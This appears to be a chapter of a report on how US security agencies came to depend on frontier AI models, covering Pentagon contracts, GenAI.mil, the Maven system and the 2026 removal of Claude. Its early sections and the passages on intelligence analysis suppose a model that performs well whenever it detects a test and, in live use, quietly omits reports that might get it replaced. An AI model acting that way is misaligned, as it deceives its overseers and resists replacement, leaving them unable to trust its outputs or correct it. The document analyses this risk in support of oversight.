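# National-security agencies as customers dependent on frontier AI models

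## What do security agencies buy from frontier AI developers?

Military and intelligence agencies now use commercial AI models from four American companies, in the same families that the public knows as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). The best-documented customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its staff use the models to write memos and contracts, read intelligence, defend networks, plan operations and help choose targets.

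What security agencies have bought partly determines whether a government would ever take a frontier AI model out of security work because nobody can verify its alignment. A few terms need defining first.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. When OpenAI launched a government edition of its chatbot in January 2025, its flagship model was GPT-4o, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), but later models have since overtaken it. An agency that wants frontier models is in practice buying a series of replacements, each of which behaves a little differently from the last.

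Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Developers train a model toward those goals by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its answers score well, rather than writing the goals in as rules. Nobody can yet determine the resulting goals from those settings with any confidence, so people infer them from what the model does.

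An agency might test a model for summarising intercepted messages on 10,000 messages for which it already has correct summaries. If the model gets every one right, it may be accurate in all circumstances. But it could also be a model that summarises accurately whenever the input looks like a test, and in live work leaves out messages that might lead the agency to replace it. The two models' outputs on the test set would be identical, so the agency cannot tell from a perfect score which one it has.

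The example is invented, but the gap in the inference is general. A model has unverified alignment if nobody has shown that it is misaligned and nobody can show that it is aligned. With present methods, this is true of every frontier model on the market. Inaccuracy and vulnerability to hacking are separate problems, and agencies have more established ways of checking for them.

### The 2025 agreements

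The Pentagon signed its best-known agreements with the developers in mid-2025 through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to spread AI across the department. OpenAI signed first, in June. On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and put the ceiling at $200 million for each of the four companies. The aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows". An AI agent can take steps as well as propose them. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of an agent booking a hotel that a chatbot could only suggest.

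Each deal is a prototype "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these agreements as flexible but legally binding, and as a way for the Pentagon to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations of a traditional contract. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, said the department requires this type of contract to scope future partnerships, and that the project could lead to a follow-on production agreement.

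A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement, not an amount it has promised to pay. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three awards, each with a ceiling of $200,000,000 and an initial obligation (money the government has legally committed) of $1,999,998, about one per cent of the ceiling. The third recipient listed is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, presumably the entity through which xAI contracted.

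OpenAI's agreement started with the same commitment. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, still listed a total of about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, although the agreement's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives about the same sum for Anthropic as of August 2025. As Breaking Defense reported at the time, the Pentagon would reach the widely repeated figure of $800 million only if it exercised every option on all four contracts. The obligations understate what the government spends on these models, because agencies also get access to them under other contracts, through cloud companies and through contractors such as the data-analysis firm Palantir.

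The official notices describe the purpose only as addressing "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and enterprise domains. This could cover a wide range of work, judging by a list that CDAO drew up in 2024 for an earlier AI programme and that DefenseScoop cited for context. The list's warfighting uses include logistics, operational planning, weapons development, intelligence and cyber operations, and its enterprise uses include personnel, health records, procurement and legal compliance.

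The companies described the work differently in their announcements. OpenAI (2025) listed health care for service members, acquisition data and "proactive cyber defense", and said every use had to fit its usage policies, which then barred developing or using weapons. Anthropic promised working prototypes that it would train further on the Pentagon's own data. Google offered computer chips and cloud capacity along with its models (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). The announcements left open who would decide which uses were permitted, and a dispute over that led the Pentagon to remove Claude in 2026.

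### How the government versions differ

Agency staff cannot paste sensitive material into a public chatbot, so developers sell government versions. These differ from the public product mainly in where the model runs, who has approved it and what happens to the data. In at least one case, the model also behaves differently.

Hosting varies by product. An agency using ChatGPT Gov, the January 2025 product, installs the software in its own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud and manages security itself. ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon launched on 31 August 2026, runs in an environment that engineers built separately from the commercial service. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who called the preparation "arduous" and said that its security had to satisfy two agencies, one for military networks and one for signals intelligence.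 Claude Gov, Anthropic's line for national-security customers, runs on Amazon's cloud. Google can supply its cloud as "air-gapped" equipment, with no connection to outside networks.

Developers' main promise about data is to keep it separate. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) commits the company to keeping what staff enter inside the government environment and to not training its public or commercial models on it. This protects secrets, but it probably also makes it harder for the developer to see how its model behaves in use. The developer may still keep some control. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in February that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered set of protections, for its Pentagon work.

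Agencies can buy models that have been changed to refuse fewer requests. Public models decline some requests, and intelligence analysts who work with classified material every day encounter this more than most users. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also says that they read intelligence documents better, are more skilled in languages that matter to national security, and went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Outside researchers who test the public Claude for bad behaviour are therefore studying a related model, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to Claude Gov.

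OpenAI's approach to refusals changed over the same period. In 2025 it sold ChatGPT Gov under the same usage policies as its other services. A year later it described the safeguards on the Pentagon version as "supporting all lawful uses".

Claude Gov is easy to confuse with "Claude for Government", a separate offering that the General Services Administration arranged for all three branches of government at a price of $1 (GSA, 2025). Grok for Government began in July 2025 as a collective name for everything xAI sells to public bodies, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. The version that reached Pentagon staff in August 2026 comes from the supplier Starshield AI. MeriTalk lists among its features a choice of reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" that store an office's way of doing a task. Gemini for Government checks its answers against stored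 Google search results to reduce invented facts. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some service members worried this would let in unreliable web material.

### Which models run on which networks

The Pentagon separates its computer networks by the sensitivity of the information they carry, and approval to run a model on one tier does not automatically extend to the next. Much of the everyday work involves controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must still protect. Cloud systems that handle it need approval at Impact Level 5, which Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* describes as the department's security grade for sensitive unclassified data. The higher tiers are SIPRNet for Secret information and JWICS for Top Secret information.

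| Tier | Models and hosting on the public record |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary unclassified | ChatGPT Enterprise, for administrative work at the Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Controlled unclassified (Impact Level 5) | OpenAI models on Azure (2024); Gemini for Government (December 2025); ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government (August 2026) |
| Secret (Impact Level 6) | Google's air-gapped cloud has approval as a host |
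| Top Secret | Claude Gov; OpenAI models on Azure; Google's cloud has approval as a host |

The 2024 entry comes from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024). For the top tier, Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) relied on a person familiar with the product. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models on Azure had won approval at the highest classification level earlier that year. Approval doesn't establish use, because an approved cloud may have no frontier model on it and an approved model may have few users. There is evidence that Claude is used, since Anthropic says that Palantir built it into "mission workflows on classified networks". In early 2026 xAI also reached a deal to run Grok on classified systems, according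 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a web portal for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. That day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to every member of the department, telling them to log in and build the tool into their work "immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

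The portal passed one million unique users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reported from a panel discussion with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, that it had about 1.5 million users by May 2026, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI in the whole department a year earlier. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported 1.7 million users at the start of July and said staff had built more than 100,000 custom agents.

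In September, the number of people who had ever used the portal was still 1.7 million, out of about three million personnel. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a more telling estimate from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, that about 500,000 people use generative AI "pretty much every day to do their jobs". Mazol also said the department would spread frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks. Because he described this as a future step, Edwards's July article may be wrong that the portal already hosted products at higher classification levels.

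*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer, two days after Mazol put the all-time total at 1.7 million. The weekly count is higher than the all-time total, so either the portal grew very suddenly or the two officials were counting different things. The 1.7 million figure has more support.

The portal is used mostly for paperwork. OpenAI lists summarising policy documents, drafting procurement material and producing compliance checklists as uses. Officials have spoken proudly of using it for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Early users told reporters it was good for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted it could do much more, and one defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself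 into". OpenAI and Pentagon officials both told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.

### The Maven Smart System

Combat work uses a different product, the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other feeds into one display for commanders and analysts. The government owns it and Palantir developed it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The system grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner and left in 2018 after its employees protested.

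Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* explains how Maven handles targets. The system draws on more than 150 data sources. Its vision software, which engineers trained on millions of labelled images, draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool then proposes which weapon to assign to which target. None of this requires a chatbot, but Maven also uses frontier models, and CDAO's July 2025 announcement lists it among the platforms with "embedded" generative AI. Processing text is the obvious use for these models. Officials say the department uses Maven to process about six million pages a day.

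Maven had more than 20,000 active users in March 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps extended access from selected units to every command, including the reserves. The original May 2024 contract was worth $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. Under a March 2026 memo, Maven is to become a "program of record", with a protected line in the department's multi-year budget. The frontier-model agreements, with about $2 million committed to each company, have no comparable status. However, a model inside Maven benefits from Maven's permanence for as long as it stays there.

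Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said the system had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older IT systems and was moving into logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The American system supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, and NATO acquired its own version in March 2025. In such cases a foreign military relies on an American company's product, and Ukraine relied on a system that another government controlled.

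### How much rests on each use

Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, divides its AI work into enterprise, intelligence and warfighting layers, and says warfighting is the main focus. The large user numbers come almost entirely from the enterprise layer, where the least depends on the model. The uses differ in how much harm an error would do and whether a person would notice it before it took effect.

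Drafting ranks lowest on both counts. Without the model, people would write their own memos, but more slowly. Someone who knows the subject would usually read the text before it was circulated and could catch mistakes. This check becomes less reliable as the volume of text grows, and half a million daily users produce a lot of it.

Cyber defence is harder to classify. A model that only explains alerts to an analyst is doing something close to drafting. But an agent with permission to change settings on a live network can do damage in seconds, and could use the access it needs to fix security holes to create new ones. In their announcements, the developers describe "supporting" cyber defence and interpreting security data, which suggests the milder use. Goodwin (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute over Claude, goes further and lists cyber operations among the "mission-critical applications"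 for which the Pentagon and other agencies used Claude until the end of February 2026.

Goodwin's list also includes intelligence analysis, which is hard to check. It would take 20,000 people, each reading 300 pages a day, to get through the six million daily pages, so nobody compares the summaries with all the source material. An analyst can catch a false statement by looking up the document behind it, but that doesn't reveal a relevant report the model left out, as in the invented example of the intercepted messages. A misaligned model could do harm this way for a long time before anyone had reason to suspect it.

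Operational planning, which Goodwin lists together with modelling and simulation, uses such summaries as input. If a plan contains a flawed assumption about an enemy's fuel or a bridge's strength, many units receive orders based on it. Staff officers review plans, and a good staff will find a bad assumption if it has time.

Targeting support is the most consequential purchase. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026, or about one every three minutes. Tom's Hardware cites a report that one Army corps, using Maven, matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people. Both figures come from people with an interest in the system's success, and neither separates the contribution of the frontier models from that of the vision software. If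 they are even roughly right, the time available to examine each target has shrunk a great deal.

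## How does using a model turn into depending on it?

An agency depends on a tool to the extent that losing it would leave work undone, late or badly done. User counts don't measure this, because half a million people can use a tool every day that their employer could do without. How much an agency would lose also varies with whether it has to give up one model, one developer or all frontier models.

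Dependence on a particular model causes trouble when that version becomes unavailable, even if the developer offers a newer one the next day, because the agency's staff know the old version's quirks and its test results describe the old version. Dependence on a developer matters when a ban, contract dispute, court order or bankruptcy makes everything that company sells unavailable, though the agency can still buy from a competitor. Dependence on frontier models as a class matters only if the agency has to work without any of them.

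An agency is unlikely to lose access to all frontier models by accident, because several suppliers would have to fail at once. But concerns about unverified alignment could lead it to give them all up. If an agency removed Claude only because nobody could show that it was aligned, the same reason would apply to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so switching to one of them wouldn't solve the problem. Switching would help if the agency had evidence against one model in particular, or better grounds for trusting another.

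Officials sometimes blur these levels of dependence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". His remedy, having models from several vendors, reduces dependence on any one developer but not on frontier models as a class. It could increase dependence on the class if it makes staff more willing to hand work to AI.

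### How dependence builds up

An agency can come to depend on a model through software it buys from other companies. In March 2026, two people told Reuters that the Maven Smart System contained prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows built with Claude. After President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic, Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven, according to one source in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. The Pentagon could order the change but needed its contractor to make it. Later that month, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was making Maven a permanent program while Maven still used Claude to analyse data.

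Approvals add to the delay. Before a system runs on a government network, a named official has to give it written authority to operate. Security accreditation is also specific to each product. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government each have their own accreditation for controlled unclassified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. An agency can therefore switch quickly only if the replacement is already approved for the network it will run on. ExecutiveGov reported in July that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents that would do some of the paperwork for authority to operate. If the pilot succeeds, replacements should arrive sooner, but the approval process will then rely on generative AI too.

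Users also adapt their work to the model they have. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so a prompt refined over months for one may work poorly with another. Losing a model matters more when staff have built custom agents on it. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes a tool on GenAI.mil that lets staff who can't program build agents by describing them in ordinary language. Typical agents summarise action items or draft award submissions. Staff would presumably have to rebuild and recheck them if Gemini disappeared.

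The number of such agents is uncertain. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put it at more than 100,000 at the end of June 2026. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored, claims more than half a million, including 40,000 in the first week. Even the higher figure would show little about dependence without data on how many agents people still use, because someone who builds an agent to try out the tool and then forgets about it loses nothing if the agent is removed.

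Lost skills are harder to replace than lost prompts. The Army built a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it, which they would otherwise learn by searching manuals or asking experienced colleagues, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The chatbot saves senior recruiters time, but junior recruiters may get less practice working through the rules, and some of them will later be the senior recruiters others ask when the chatbot fails. Staff cuts create dependence faster. If about 20 people using Maven really can match a 2,000-person targeting cell, a commander who has cut the cell to that size and then loses Maven can't reassemble the other 1,980 people in a week.

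Adversaries can create dependence even if an agency keeps its old skills. A force that stopped using AI and returned to its earlier pace of work would be no worse off than before if its opponent had no AI either, but it could be dangerously slow against an opponent with comparable models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. The frontier model's share of that increase is unknown. Still, a military that believes an enemy could work at such a pace will be reluctant to give up its own models, and it may have to decide without knowing how good the enemy's are.

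### An example with invented figures

Suppose an intelligence unit produces 100 reports a day with its current model, 70 while it adapts to a rival model, and 40 with no model. Over 180 days, it would produce (100 − 70) × 180 = 5,400 fewer reports with the rival and (100 − 40) × 180 = 10,800 fewer with no model. These figures are invented, and the result changes considerably with the assumptions.

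| Assumption | Reports lost with the rival | Reports lost with no model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 5,400 | 10,800 |
| Output with the rival climbs steadily from 70 to 100 over the 180 days | 2,700 | 10,800 |
| The rival needs 30 days for approval, and the unit has no model meanwhile | 6,300 | 10,800 |
| Analysts have kept enough skill to produce 80 a day unaided | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| The period is a year, and the rival matches the old model after day 180 | 5,400 | 21,900 |

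How much analysts can produce without a model matters most. If they can still produce 80 reports a day by themselves, they lose less by working without a model than by struggling with an unfamiliar one. An agency that wants to be able to stop using frontier models therefore has a reason to keep training people to work without them, even though this looks wasteful while the models are running well.

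How long the losses last matters almost as much. Losses from switching models stop once the unit has adapted, but losses from having no model continue until the withdrawal ends. This is a particular problem when a model is withdrawn because its alignment is unverified. Nobody knows when researchers will be able to verify alignment, so an agency can't tell its commanders how long they would have to work without a model.

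The arithmetic also gives every report the same value. In practice, a unit that could write only 40 would drop the least useful ones first, so it would probably lose less than 60 per cent of the total value. The arithmetic also assumes that the current model's reports are sound. If the model were leaving out important intelligence, some of the 100 daily reports would be worse than useless, and withdrawal would do less harm than the table suggests. The agency can't correct for this because it doesn't know whether the model is leaving anything important out.

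### How deep the dependence goes

Some Pentagon staff say the unclassified tools are too limited to depend on. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no application programming interface (API) access, which lets other software send requests to a model directly. The official also couldn't build agents on it or connect it to an email inbox. The official claimed to do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems.

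The complaint about agents seems to conflict with the Agent Designer tool and with a July Navy photograph, printed with Vincent's own article, that shows sailors in Hawaii learning to build agents. The official may have meant agents that act across several systems, which need connections that GenAI.mil lacked. Either way, a chatbot that staff open in a separate window and paste text into is much easier to remove than one that runs inside other software.

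But habits are changing. Another official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The rule is partly meant to make people learn the tool, but it also makes AI a required step in their work.

The published productivity figures cover individual tasks. MeriTalk reports two from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, for tools his team built. An agent developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another tool cut a reporting process for the World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick did not compare the quality of the results. A large time saving also doesn't prove deep dependence. If the soldiers still know the 100-hour method, losing the agent adds 85 hours each time they run the workflow. If they have forgotten that method, or have committed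 the saved hours to other work, losing the agent is more disruptive.

The best evidence against deep dependence at the classified level is that the Pentagon replaced Claude over a period of months. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said "it's already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both men have an interest in this account, because Palantir sells the system and Michael's department is fighting Anthropic in court. Even if they are entirely right, the Pentagon replaced one developer's model with other frontier models, which is little evidence about whether it could do without all of them.

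### When the supplier stops the service

An agency can lose access to a model without choosing to. Developers routinely retire older models as newer ones replace them, and customers have to switch by a set date. For an ordinary business, this may mean an afternoon of retesting. An agency may have to repeat security checks and adjust software that contractors maintain, all by the developer's deadline unless its contract guarantees the old version for longer. Developers can also suspend particular functions for safety reasons, as OpenAI said it would do with tool use by its most capable models in September 2026.

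Suppliers sometimes cut off a security customer over what it does with the product. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review nine days after the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that Microsoft had disabled certain Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

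Smith didn't name the unit, but extracts from The Guardian in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* identify it as Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. Microsoft's review relied on the company's own business records, which showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft did not look at the customer's stored content. A supplier can therefore end a service on fairly indirect evidence of how the customer uses it.

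The cut-off seems to have done limited damage. The Guardian's sources said that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still sells the ministry other services, including cloud and AI language translation. Moving data is probably easier than moving work that depends on an AI model, though, because a replacement model behaves differently from the old one, while stored recordings are the same on any cloud.

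### The BlackBerry case

The US government had an earlier scare over losing a commercial service that its security agencies used. In 2001, NTP, a Virginia company that held patents but made no products, sued Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry email device. NTP won before a jury, and in August 2003 the judge ordered RIM to stop selling BlackBerrys and providing the service in the United States, but suspended the order during the appeal. By late 2005 the case was back before him, and a shutdown was a real possibility.

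On 8 November 2005 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest. Ebner's *The BlackBerry Case* quotes this filing and a second one from February 2006 at length. Ebner was one of RIM's lawyers and argues RIM's side, but he gives page references for his quotations. The department called it "imperative" that any order include a mechanism to keep the federal government's devices working. United Press International's *Networking* (2005) quotes the department's argument that the order would stop RIM from providing services "essential for the federal government".

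A federal statute already protected the government's use of patented inventions. If the government uses an invention without permission, the patent holder can claim compensation but can't have a court stop the use. NTP didn't want to stop government use either. *District Court Denies Attempt to Stay Proceedings and Rejects a Purported Settlement*, from NTP's law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding, stated that the order would not affect government users or first responders.

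Nobody had a list of those users. No central office bought the government's BlackBerrys, so the Justice Department warned that identifying the users might require an inventory of every agency, Congress and the courts. It asked for 90 days to compile a list, according to Out-Law. JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown* (2006) reported that by February the department had a list of 138 agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the FBI. Estimates put the number of federal users at up to 200,000.

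The department also doubted that RIM could cut off everyone else while keeping government users connected. One of its suggestions was to delay the shutdown and stop only new sales to private customers (Perton, 2006, *DOJ begs judge to halt Blackberry shutdown*). Even with the exemption, the network would have been less useful to the government, because officials used their BlackBerrys to reach contractors and other private parties.

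The judge let the department argue at the hearing on 24 February 2006 but rejected its other key requests, according to Larson (2006), in *Court Says Feds Can Argue At BlackBerry Hearing*. He issued no order that day and said the companies should have settled. A week later RIM paid NTP $612.5 million for a licence, and the service continued. Ebner, a lawyer for one side, thinks the difficulty of protecting exempt users was probably the main reason the judge held back. This is a guess, because the companies settled before any ruling.

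The government intervened to keep its BlackBerry service before it had counted its users, so it never had to find out how well it could work without the devices. The product's reliability was not in dispute. The Pentagon has a better count of the people who use GenAI.mil, but it may have the same trouble tracking the use of models inside contractors' software. Lawyers told Reuters in March 2026 that they expected Lockheed Martin and other defence contractors to have to remove Anthropic's tools from their own supply chains.

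## What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude?

The Pentagon removed Claude in 2026 after Anthropic refused to let it use the model for everything the law allows. Its forces were using Claude in a war at the time, so the case is the best available test of whether a security agency can give up a model it relies on.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Two officials told Semafor that in some cases it was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work (Albergotti, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, 2025). They also complained that Anthropic had turned down contractors who wanted to use Claude for some federal law-enforcement tasks, including surveillance of US citizens.

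### The quarrel over "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" (officials also say "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side disputes these facts, which come from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the lawsuits that followed.

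Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon's version of Claude, and it couldn't directly see what the military did with the model.

In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind surveillance technology. He said the government can legally buy data that private firms have collected, and could use AI to analyse all of it, which was never practical before. He said AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for weapons that fire without human involvement, and have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. He also asked who would oversee a large army of drones with no soldiers deciding what to shoot at. He conceded that democracies might one day need such weapons, and said Anthropic accepted 98 or 99 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted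 to do.

The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the department's own policies restrict fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes Emil Michael: "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Another official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". A commander who has planned an operation around a model has good reason not to want to debate with its supplier whether the contract covers that operation.

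Michael thought this had nearly happened. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations.

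The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic rejected the offer, saying the accompanying "legalese" let the military disregard the limits. The two sides said they agreed on much of what the military should not do, but the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's consent to change limits written into the contract. It can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons without asking anyone outside government.

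### The break

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the contract language.

Hegseth threatened to take one of two actions if Anthropic refused. The Pentagon might designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats rested on conflicting grounds, since he was considering both banning Claude as a danger to national security and requisitioning it as essential.

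Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X the same day and wrote, "This decision is final", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email the next day.

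Hegseth's post had barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but the formal letter was narrower. As Gold reported in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label* (2026), Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion. Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single model vendor.

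### The removal order and the war with Iran

On 6 March a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, by 2 September. Contractors had the same period to stop using the products on Pentagon work. The systems included those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News, which published the memo in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

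Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider one only for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national-security operations and for which "no viable alternative exists", and the unit asking for it had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. Claude could therefore stay longest in the work that the Pentagon would find hardest to do without it. A sabotaged model might also do the most harm in that work, so the exemptions relied heavily on those plans.

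The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and American forces used Claude in the campaign. A source told CBS News that they used Claude mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than an analyst could. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

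The phase-out period permitted this use, but it fits awkwardly with the finding that Claude was a significant risk. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The officials may never have thought sabotage likely. They may also have judged that removing a working tool in the first weeks of a war was more dangerous than keeping it for a few months, which would be reasonable even if the risk was real.

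### How long the removal took

Some parts of the military moved quickly. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. The change took much longer across all classified systems. On 10 September, eight days after Davies's deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported.

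Michael didn't say whether he meant 90 per cent of users, systems or tasks. These could be very different amounts of work, and the last 10 per cent may well have been the hardest to replace.

In early October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, Polish broadcaster TVN24's account of a BBC report. That was about a month after the deadline and a little over seven months after Trump's order. The BBC found no explanation for the delay. Exemptions from Davies could account for some of it.

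The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and gathering intelligence in the week before its October announcement, and that the model had supported operations against Iran. They described Claude as part of Maven, where analysts fed it data from satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

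If Claude was still doing this inside Maven in late September, Michael was wrong. But TVN24 gives a date only for the continued use in general, not for the work in Maven, so Palantir may have replaced Claude there while other offices kept it. Nobody outside the department can check Michael's claim or the BBC's anonymous sources. On either account, some classified work still ran on Claude after the deadline. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst who used to work at the Pentagon, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration with Maven had made it hard to remove quickly.

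### Use that continued or grew

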